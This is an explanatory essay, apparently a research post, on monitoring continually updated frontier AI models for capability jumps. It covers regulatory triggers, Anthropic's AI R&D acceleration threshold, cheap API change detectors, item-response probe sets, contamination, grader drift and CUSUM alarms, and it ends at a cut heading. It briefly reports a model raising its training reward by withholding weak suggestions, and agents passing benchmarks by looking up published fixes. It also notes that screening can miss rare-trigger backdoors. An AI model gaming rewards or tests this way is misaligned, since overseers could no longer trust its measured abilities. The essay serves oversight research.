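New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, with a yearly review of the framework. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit would be far too slow to detect a jump, but it could reveal that a developer had skipped tests it had promised to run.

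### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Most thresholds in these policies concern how capable a model is. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can also be met by a change in the rate of progress, which makes it a test for a trend break. To meet it this way, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

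Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which doubles the slope on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year.

Anthropic concluded in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident than before. The public version put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

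METR had access to the private version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

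That criticism is persuasive. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 1.5%, so it is impossible to tell from the figure of 1.97 which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it.

Zinner also traced how Anthropic's position changed in the documents for its stock market listing. The first, on 26 October, warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, Anthropic added that this had happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public evidence, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already met it. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system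 card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, Anthropic announced that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend that includes future models. Allowing for expected progress also triggers an evaluation sooner. Suppose the rate of progress doubles overnight and an evaluator tracks the average rate over the past 12 months. That average is only 1.25 times the old rate after three months and 1.5 times after six, and it takes a year to double. A forecast can avoid this delay but is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative,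 because Anthropic had redacted it. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports on its extra precautions, with at least one outside reviewer, but does not itself require another capability test. The precautions include detailed logging of Anthropic's internal AI development, which could help detect later changes.

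### When no update counts as a new model

If a developer updated a coding agent every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, and each update lengthened the agent's time horizon by 0.13%, no single update would be noticeable. After 880 updates, or about six months, the time horizon would be about 3.1 times as long. The developer would still call it the same model and offer it to the same users.

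| Trigger | Would it fire? |
|---|---|
| New model or wider use | No |
| Fourfold growth in effective compute (retired) | Perhaps only after years |
| Six months of fine-tuning (retired) | Yes, after six months |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Yes, within three to six months |
| Anthropic's "significantly more capable" rule | Yes, if someone measures the total gain |
| OpenAI's automated tests | Yes, if they run on later checkpoints and the score passes the indicator |
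| EU six-month report | Yes, unless another exemption applies |
| California's "substantially modified" rule | Depends on the developer's definition |

The old compute trigger would be slow to respond to live training. If live training used 0.1% of the original effective compute each day, the total would take 3,000 days, or about eight years, to quadruple. The retired rule about months of fine-tuning would work better, because it counted accumulated changes, however small each one was.

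Anthropic's current wording compares a model with those whose risks the company has already analysed publicly, so small gains add up against a fixed reference. Such gains would not trigger a rule that compared each checkpoint only with the one before it. OpenAI's framework also covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large increases in capability, but the company has to measure the increase before it knows whether the rule applies.

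European law treats a model and the same developer's later versions of it as one model, so the developer's duties continue through every update. A developer that released an update every five hours could not run a two-week evaluation before each one, so it would have to decide which updates matter. To decide, it would need a quick test of each checkpoint, or at least of a regular sample, and a record of the total change since the last full evaluation.

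A sudden jump at one checkpoint is even harder to detect. The calendar rules would catch it only at the next full test. Of the triggers in the table, only OpenAI's automated tests could flag it within days, and only if the company ran them every few days on tasks sensitive to the new ability.

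## What can be measured between evaluations?

A monitor that runs between scheduled evaluations can check whether the model has changed and whether it has become more capable. Detecting a change costs far less than measuring capability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an hourly check for changes that costs about 14 cents a year for each model. The maker of a daily capability test that gives 50 programming tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said on Hacker News that the test costs $100 to $150 a day at API prices and that the daily results were still too uncertain to be very useful.

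### Candidate signals

During live training, a developer already has the reward for every batch. But the reward depends on the tasks users bring, and it can rise without any gain in ability, as it did when Cursor's Tab model learned to withhold weak suggestions. Cursor also warns that when a coding benchmark is taken from public software projects, agents can look up the published fix. A training reward for passing tests has the same weakness. Held-out loss, the prediction error on text kept out of training, is precise and takes little compute to measure, but it barely changes when a model gains one narrow skill.

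Records of real use are also easy to collect. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI agent that conducts job interviews and used support tickets to check its ratings. They divided the number of tickets about interviews by the number about technical issues to cancel out changes in traffic. This ratio fell by about 10% a month. However, only some people who experience a failure complain, and the mix of candidates changed during that time. Such records also don't show abilities that users never ask for.

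Internal features might give early warning of a jump, as in the grokking example, but only if the mechanism behind it is already known. Some existing tools use a network's internals to choose test inputs that are especially sensitive to changes in the weights. These tools can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more capable. Probe sets measure capability most directly, and their cost depends mainly on how long each task takes.

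| Signal | Cost of a reading | Delay | Noise | Closeness to a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token change test | Far below a cent | Hours to days | Low | None |
| Probe set of short questions | Low | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Moderate |
| Probe set of agent tasks | About $2 to $3 per attempt | Hours | High with few tasks | High if the tasks are well chosen |
| Training reward | Almost nothing | Almost none | Moderate, and shifts with the tasks | Low |
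| Held-out loss | Very low | Minutes | Very low | Low |
| Records of real use | Low, unless people review them | Days to weeks | High | Low |
| Internal features | Low once someone knows the mechanism | Possibly negative | Largely unknown | High for known mechanisms only |

### Has the model changed?

Log-probability tracking works for outsiders who reach a model through an API, the interface providers offer to other software. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones with each answer. The monitor sends the letter "x", asks for a single token and records these values. They fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because the provider handles requests in varying batches and on varying hardware. The monitor therefore calculates each token's mean log-probability in an older and a newer set of samples, then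 averages the absolute differences over all tokens. To check whether chance could explain the result, the monitor shuffles the samples between the two sets many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. An altered model gave a larger difference than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A test of 100 algebra questions reached 88% and cost $332 a year. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but all the methods were less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

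They then monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) every hour for over four months. With hourly checks, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they reported a change only if the difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details.

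Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log-probabilities. Their next method, B3IT, needs only the output token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A model should then always choose its most probable token, and for most prompts it does. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied and the answer varies. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. In the researchers' analysis, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change falls to zero on an ordinary prompt but grows without limit on a tied one.

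The monitor finds border inputs by trying many short prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. It samples each one 50 times as a reference, and from then on queries five of them three times each. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model with two tied tokens gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4. If the prompts are independent, the probability that this happens on all five is (1/4)⁵, about 1 in 1,000.

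With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, B3IT ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 90% of the time. The best other method that sees only output tokens did so 61% of the time. The researchers ran B3IT daily on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice from the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin considers small changes acceptable but wants providers to disclose them so users can check their own applications.

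An alarm from either method is only a reason to look further, because new hardware, a different system prompt, a compressed copy of the same model or a change that makes the model worse can also set it off. Honest providers also adjust temperature and repetition penalties without documenting it, so *API-TAIL* (2026) compares a model with a range of legitimate configurations instead of a single reference. Other detectors use signals that should depend less on these settings, though they don't measure whether the model has improved either. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses to call, which small changes in the prompt rarely affect, and distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints it tested. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the generated text, such as vocabulary and emotional tone.

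A continually learning system is always changing, so a sensitive change detector would raise an alarm at nearly every checkpoint. These methods are more useful for models that are supposed to be frozen. As long as they detect no change, an evaluator has some reason to think that the results of the last full test still apply to the weights. They do not check for the effects of new tools, a growing memory or longer reasoning, because a request for one token uses none of these.

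### A test for shifts in one behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether a particular behaviour has changed by more than a chosen amount. The evaluator gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour of interest. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the two models will differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

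(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the scores of the original and current models, φ is the network's output, and ε is the tolerance, the amount of change the evaluator accepts. If the real difference is within the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore raises an alarm at 20. The evaluator can check after every prompt and stop at any time, and the risk of a false alarm stays below 5%. If the bets increase wealth by 3% per prompt, the alarm comes after about 100 prompts.

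The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and measured how toxic the models' answers were. With 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3, and false alarms stayed under 5%. In a second experiment, they compared Llama 3's translations with those of a much better translation model. They set the tolerance to the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt, so that better prompting alone would not trigger an alarm. The test still detected the better model in nearly every run after only 100 samples.

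When the score measures a capability, as it does for translation, this comes close to detecting a gain, but the evaluator must still check whether the scores rose or fell. Richter and colleagues present the test as a screening tool and note that it can miss isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare prompt activates. The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single comparison. A five-hour cycle produces 880 checkpoints in six months, and an evaluator who started a new test for each one could expect up to 44 false alarms.

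### How to build a probe set

To find out whether a system has become more capable, an evaluator needs tasks that it sometimes fails. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, explains which tasks are most useful. It describes each test item by a difficulty and a slope:

probability of success = sigmoid(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). When ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. The slope determines how sharply success depends on ability, and an item with a wrong answer key often has a slope near zero. With a slope of 1, raising ability from 0 to 1 lifts the success rate on an item of difficulty 0 from 50% to 73%, but on an item of difficulty 3 only from 5% to 12%.

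The information one answer gives about ability is slope² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. It is greatest at p = 0.5. Much easier or harder items can still contribute, but an evaluator needs many more of them.

| Success rate on each item | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 30% or 70% | 119 |
| 10% or 90% | 278 |
| 5% or 95% | 526 |
| 1% or 99% | 2,525 |

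Item response theory also lets an evaluator change the questions between runs. Suppose a system with ability 0 answers items of difficulty 0 on Monday and items of difficulty 1 on Tuesday, all with a slope of 1. Its raw score falls from 50% to 27%, but the estimate of its ability stays at 0. A developer can therefore keep a large bank of items and draw a new sample for each run. With 5,000 items in the bank, 100 per run and a run every five hours, each item appears about once every ten days.

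Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested these ideas on saved checkpoints of six language models. They estimated the slopes and difficulties from the results of 102 other models. Their method then chose the most informative next item given the answers so far. With 50 items per benchmark, their measure of step-to-step fluctuation fell from 19.1 for plain accuracy on random items to 6.5. Scoring random items on the ability scale reduced it only to 15.7, so most of the gain came from choosing items of suitable difficulty. The method also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per 100 items compared with 0.75 for random selection.

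With frequent monitoring, fully adaptive selection will keep giving the same items to a system whose ability hardly changes. Drawing at random from items of roughly the right difficulty exposes each item less often and keeps most of the precision.

A monitor for jumps should also include some items that are far too hard for the current system. They add little to the estimate of current ability, but unexpected success on them is strong evidence of a change. If a system has a 1% chance of solving each of 20 hard items, it solves three or more in only about one run in 1,000.

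Setting up the scale is the difficult part, because few frontier models are available to calibrate it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) calibrates with both records of right and wrong answers and the probabilities that some models assign to each option. Calibration also fails at the top of the range. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no earlier model has solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. A system that suddenly solved many of them would clearly have improved, but the scale could not measure by how much until someone recalibrated it.

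Cost is the main constraint on measuring agents. If an agent succeeds at half of its tasks, a single run of 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which explains the wide daily uncertainty in the Claude Code test. That test takes its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. A SWE-bench co-author recommended on Hacker News running 300 tasks 5 or 10 times a day. This would cut the standard error to about 1.3 points or less, but at $2 to $3 per attempt it would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

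Easily graded tasks can also measure the wrong thing. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked the software's maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed the automated tests, and they would have rejected much of it. A probe score can therefore rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

### Changes hidden in the average

An average can hide a jump in one skill, and it can also hide opposite changes on individual items. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) studied this with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The index divides the change in score by the standard error of the difference, and a value beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable. Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small open models, ten times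 each, and applied the index to each question as clinicians would to a patient.

From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The index classified 11.0% of the questions as reliably better and 10.3% as reliably worse, so the small gain was the net result of larger changes in both directions. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of the questions better and 12.7% worse. Over half of the questions could not show any change, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Asking each question once instead of ten times missed 42% of the changes that the index found, and a quarter of the changes it did flag were not reliable.

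These counts are probably too high, because Cacioli used one standard error for all questions. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong have almost no noise, so including them lowers the standard error. For the Llama models, a change of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. But if an unchanged model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. The larger shifts are more convincing. Half of Llama's reliable changes were at least five answers in ten, which would happen by chance on such a question only about 4% of the time. A monitor that tracks individual questions should therefore estimate the noise separately for each one.

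### Tests that leak into learning

A continually learning system can learn from its own tests. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of models on data containing different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more. A system that took the same fixed probe set every five hours would see each item 100 times in three weeks. It would probably learn less than those models did, since it would see the questions without the official answers. Any feedback on its attempts would make that difference smaller.

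To prevent this, the evaluator can copy the system, turn off updates to the copy's weights and memory, run the probes on the copy and then delete it. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) used a similar precaution with agents that learn from one task to the next. It froze what each agent had learned partway through a series of tasks and tested that material only on later tasks, so none of it could have come from the test. Outsiders usually cannot freeze a commercial system, so they need fresh test items. One way to get them, described in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), is to replace a fixed test with many controlled variants of each question.

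Choosing between checkpoints by their probe scores biases the winning score, even if the questions stay secret. If a developer tests ten equally capable checkpoints on 1,000 items each, all with a true success rate of 50%, and deploys the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.4 points too high on average, and the series will appear to show progress. In *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a study of learning robots, the final audit uses fresh test environments that the system gets only after it has committed to an update, and the learning process never has access to the results. A probe set for detecting jumps needs the same separation from the tests that developers use to choose between updates.

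### When the measuring process changes

Scores can also move because the test has changed. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises experiments in which Anthropic ran the same agentic coding benchmark with six different allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest allocations. Moderate extra resources mostly prevented spurious crashes, but larger amounts helped agents solve problems that they otherwise could not. Skipping tasks can change a score too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 350 of them would score 73% if the missing problems were left out and 70% if they counted as failures.

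Removing faulty test items can raise a system's score even when the system hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that an automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, as broken. If a system passed half of all the tasks but none of the broken ones, removing the broken ones would raise its score from 50% to 69%. Faulty items also make up a growing share of a system's failures as its score approaches the maximum. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. METR found this on only 1 of 27 problems, but OpenAI had audited problems that models often failed, where such tests would be concentrated.

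Changes among human graders can hide real progress. Between March and August 2026, reviewers used a detailed checklist to score 2,611 recordings of the job interviews that Zhang and Esposito studied. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches of interviews. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the whole period. Because both reviewers had scored the same batches, the researchers could separate differences in the reviewers' severity from changes in the agent. After this adjustment, scores rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month, for a total improvement of 0.53. The first reviewer's scores alone rose by a similar amount, 0.124 a month.

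A single correction for each reviewer would not have been enough, because the second reviewer was much stricter than the first about delays in the agent's speech but almost agreed with the first about the structure of the conversation. The same precautions apply when AI models do the grading, because a new version of the grading model is in effect a new reviewer.

The largest step in the agent's adjusted score came around the start of June, seven weeks after the last recorded update to the live system, and nothing in the firm's records explained it. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the cause was an unrecorded change, an update by the model's supplier or a different mix of candidates. They estimated that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer rule out a change as large as the biggest it had seen around any of its own updates. Because they had only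 14 batches of data, the plausible range for that estimate was 1 to 21 weeks.

An evaluator can detect many of these problems by running a frozen reference model on the same items, with the same software and graders. If the reference model's score moves by more than its usual noise, the measuring process has probably changed. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a continually trained model, argues that evaluation should establish what changed relative to the starting checkpoint, which makes that checkpoint a natural reference. Subtracting the reference's score from the current model's removes errors that affect both equally, but makes the result about 1.4 times as noisy if the two scores are equally uncertain. As the learning system improves, the reference will eventually fail most of the items that suit the newer version. The evaluator should then choose a new reference and run it alongside the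 old one for a while before switching, so that the two parts of the series overlap.

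## How does CUSUM turn noisy scores into an alarm?

Even if the system, the test items and the grading stay the same, a probe score varies by chance from day to day. Suppose a monitor runs a probe set of 100 items every day on a system that has long passed 20% of them. The standard error of one day's score is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points, so scores of 16% and 24% are both ordinary. If a jump then lifts the true pass rate to 24%, no single score can reveal it, because the jump is only as large as one day's standard error. Averaging over 16 days would cut the standard error to 1 point and make the jump obvious, but an evaluator would like to know sooner.

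An alarm should come soon after a change and rarely without one. The detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. The average run length is the average time to an alarm, which is the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, treats this trade-off as the central problem in designing a detector. False alarms matter because each one could start a full confirmatory evaluation.

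### Judging each day alone

The oldest solution is the control chart that Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, introduced in 1924 to monitor manufacturing. The monitor converts each score into its distance from the baseline in standard errors,

z = (score − 20)/4,

and raises an alarm when z exceeds 3, which means a score above 32%. If the noise follows a normal distribution, an unchanged system exceeds this limit with probability 0.00135 on any given day, so false alarms are 1/0.00135, or about 741, days apart on average. After the jump, z averages 1 and exceeds 3 with probability 0.023. The average delay is about 44 days.

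These figures slightly understate how often false alarms occur, because a score out of 100 follows a binomial distribution, which at a pass rate of 20% has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. Under the exact binomial distribution, an unchanged system gets 33 or more items right about once every 645 days, and 32 or more about once every 320 days. Setting the alarm at "at least 32" instead of "above 32" therefore about doubles the number of false alarms.

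The Shewhart chart's main weakness is that it ignores earlier scores. Seven scores of 27% in a row would not raise an alarm, although their average is 4.6 standard errors above the baseline. Engineers sometimes add rules about runs, such as raising an alarm after seven consecutive scores above the baseline. These rules make the chart more sensitive but cause many more false alarms, since an unchanged system would produce a run of seven about every 254 days.

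### Adding up small excesses

In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, proposed a detector that accumulates small excesses over the baseline. This is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The sum starts at zero, and each day the monitor updates it by the rule

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h, which is 5 in this example. With k = 0.5, a score above 22% increases S and a score below 22% reduces it, but never below zero. In these invented scores, the jump happens between day 4 and day 5.

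| Day | Score | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | −0.75 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 19% | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 22% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 28% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 21% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 26% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 24% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 11 | 27% | 1.75 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
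| 12 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 5.50 (alarm) |

CUSUM raises the alarm on the eighth score after the jump. The highest score is 28%, well short of the Shewhart limit.

Before the jump, z − k averages −0.5, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the jump, z − k averages +0.5, so the sum climbs. CUSUM stops the sum from going below zero because otherwise it would fall to about −100 over 200 quiet days, and after a jump it would need another 200 days to get back to zero.

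The same sum roughly shows when the jump happened and how large it was. S was last at zero on day 4, so the best estimate is that the change came just before day 5. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a formula for the new level, which adds k and the sum's average daily growth to the baseline. Here that is 20 + 4 × (0.5 + 5.5/8), or 24.75%. This estimate tends to be a little high, because a run of lucky scores makes an alarm more likely. The estimated date can also be wrong by several days, but it still helps a developer who has saved every checkpoint decide which to examine first.

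### Why k is half the jump

Page developed the rule by intuition, but it also follows from a standard way of weighing evidence, the likelihood ratio. Suppose z follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 before the change and δ after it. For each score, the likelihood ratio is the probability density of z after the change, f₁(z), divided by its density before the change, f₀(z). Its logarithm is

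ln[f₁(z)/f₀(z)] = [z² − (z − δ)²]/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

In the example δ = 1, so the log-likelihood ratio is z − 0.5, which is the amount CUSUM adds each day. For other values of δ, dividing the ratio by δ gives z − δ/2, so k should be half the jump that the evaluator wants to catch. A score halfway between the old and new averages is equally likely under both, so it isn't evidence for either.

The log-likelihood ratio for a set of independent scores is the sum of the ratios for each score. If the evaluator knew the day a jump might have happened, they could add the ratios from that day onwards. Since the day is unknown, CUSUM in effect computes the total from every possible starting day and keeps the largest, or zero if every total is negative. The update rule gives the same result without storing past scores.

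On day 12 the sum is 5.5, and e^5.5 is about 245. The scores from day 5 to day 12 are therefore about 245 times as likely if the pass rate rose to 24% just before day 5 as if it stayed at 20%. The odds of a jump are not necessarily 245 to 1, because CUSUM uses the starting day that gives the largest sum and does not account for how probable a jump was beforehand.

The derivation does not require normal noise. A pass on a single test item contributes ln(0.24/0.20), about +0.182, and a failure contributes ln(0.76/0.80), about −0.051. A day with 25 passes and 75 failures adds 0.71, close to the 0.75 in the table. A monitor that scores items this way can update the sum after each one instead of waiting for the day's full score.

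*Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Basseville and Nikiforov's 1993 textbook, also derives CUSUM from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. This test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches an upper limit, which favours a change, or a lower limit, which favours no change. Page proposed restarting the test whenever it favoured no change. If the lower limit is zero, this repeated test is identical to CUSUM.

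### How often it is wrong, and how long it takes

To choose h, an evaluator needs to know the average run length with and without a jump. Simulation can provide both, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund is quicker. Let Δ be the average daily change in the sum, ignoring the floor, and let b = h + 1.166. Then

average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²).

The 1.166 corrects for the sum usually landing somewhat past a limit, because it moves in daily steps. In the example, b is 6.166. With no jump, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives 2 × (e^6.166 − 7.166), or about 938 days between false alarms. After the jump, Δ is +0.5 and the delay is 2 × (e^−6.166 + 5.166), or about 10.3 days. More exact tables from the software company SAS give 931 and 10.4 days.

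*A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) checked the approximation by simulating 10,000 runs for each case. It reports an error of at most 2%, but in its results this holds only for shifts of up to about one standard error. For a shift of 3.5, the formula gives 1.50 readings and the simulations give 1.73, though a difference of about a quarter of a reading matters little in practice.

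Individual runs also varied widely in their simulations. With a threshold chosen to give a false alarm about every 500 readings, the standard deviation of the time to a false alarm was nearly as large as the average. After a shift of one standard error, detection took about 9 readings on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If false alarms in the daily example are similarly irregular, the chance of at least one in six months is about 18%, even though they are 931 days apart on average.

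A ten-day delay is much shorter than the average of three and a half months under six-monthly evaluations. However, CUSUM can detect only gains in abilities that the probe set covers.

CUSUM's advantage over the Shewhart chart depends on the size of the jump. In this comparison, the CUSUM figures come from the SAS tables and the Shewhart figures come from the normal distribution. The first score after the jump counts as day 1.

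| New pass rate | Jump in standard errors | CUSUM, average days to alarm | Shewhart, average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no jump) | 0 | 931 | 741 |
| 21% | 0.25 | 142 | 336 |
| 22% | 0.5 | 38 | 161 |
| 24% | 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 28% | 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 32% | 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 36% | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

For the largest jumps, the Shewhart chart is faster than CUSUM by less than a day. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that people often run both charts for this reason. If the charts' false alarms rarely coincided, running both would give a false alarm about every 410 days. Raising the Shewhart limit to 3.5 standard errors would lengthen that interval to about 765 days, and the pair would still respond quickly to a very large jump.

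CUSUM as described detects only rises. A second sum that uses −z in place of z would detect falls, which might mean the test itself had broken. According to the SAS tables, running both sums halves the average time between false alarms, to 465 days.

Another refinement, the head start, sets the sum to h/2 instead of zero after a restart, in case the system has already changed. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that with both sums running, this cuts the delay in detecting a jump of one standard error from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. A head start would suit the first days after a developer deploys an important update, but it does not help with much later jumps.

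### Choosing a jump size to look for

Nobody knows in advance how large a jump will be. Basseville and Nikiforov list three reasonable choices for the target size: the smallest jump worth detecting, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. CUSUM is optimal only for the chosen size. The SAS tables show how much a poor choice worsens detection.

| Target | k | h | Days between false alarms | Delay if rate rises to 22% | Delay if rate rises to 24% | Delay if rate rises to 28% |
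|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0.25 | 8 | 737 | 28.8 days | 11.4 days | 5.2 days |
| 24% | 0.5 | 5 | 931 | 38.0 days | 10.4 days | 4.0 days |
| 28% | 1 | 2.5 | 716 | 68.2 days | 13.4 days | 3.3 days |

The comparison is not exact because the false-alarm rates differ, but a target that is too small delays detection by a day or two when the real jump is larger, while one that is too large can delay it by a month or more when the real jump is small. For dangerous capabilities, it therefore seems sensible to set the target at the smallest jump that would justify a confirmatory evaluation.

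The generalised likelihood ratio method is an alternative that estimates both the size and date of the jump from the data. It works better when the size of the jump is unknown, but the monitor has to keep earlier results and search through them instead of summarising the past in a single number. With one score a day, that extra work is trivial.

### Why fewer false alarms cost so little delay

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms much rarer but adds little delay. If nothing has changed, the sum falls by 0.5 a day on average, so it can reach h only through a run of lucky scores. The probability that the likelihood ratio from a fixed starting day ever reaches a value A is then at most 1/A, as with the bettor's wealth in Richter and colleagues' test. In the example, a sum of h corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^h, so raising h by 1 makes false alarms about e, or 2.7, times rarer. After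 a jump, the sum rises by 0.5 a day on average, so the same increase in h adds only two days to the delay.

The SAS tables confirm this pattern. As h goes from 4 to 5 to 6, the average time between false alarms rises from 335 days to 931 and then 2,553, while the delay rises from 8.4 days to 10.4 and then 12.4. Each step nearly triples the time between false alarms but adds only 2 days to the delay, so the delay grows with the logarithm of that time. In the example, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of about 2 ln γ − 3.4 days, where γ is the average time between false alarms in days.

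Reducing false alarms to one a decade would therefore lengthen CUSUM's delay to only about 13 days. A Shewhart chart would need a limit of about 3.46 standard errors to match that false-alarm rate, and its average delay would rise from 44 days to about 142.

According to Xie and colleagues, the shortest achievable delay when false alarms are rare is about ln γ/D, where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per score after the change. For normal noise, D is δ²/2, so a detector designed for a jump half as large relative to the noise needs about four times as long to detect it.

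By the same rule, a larger daily probe set raises the alarm sooner but doesn't reduce the total number of items needed. With 400 items a day, the standard error halves to 2 points, so a rise from 20% to 24% becomes a jump of two standard errors. For k = 1 and h = 2.5, the SAS tables give a delay of about 3.3 days, though false alarms are somewhat more frequent, at one every 716 days. Over that delay the probe uses about 1,300 items, compared with about 1,040 at 100 items a day.

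### What the optimality proofs cover

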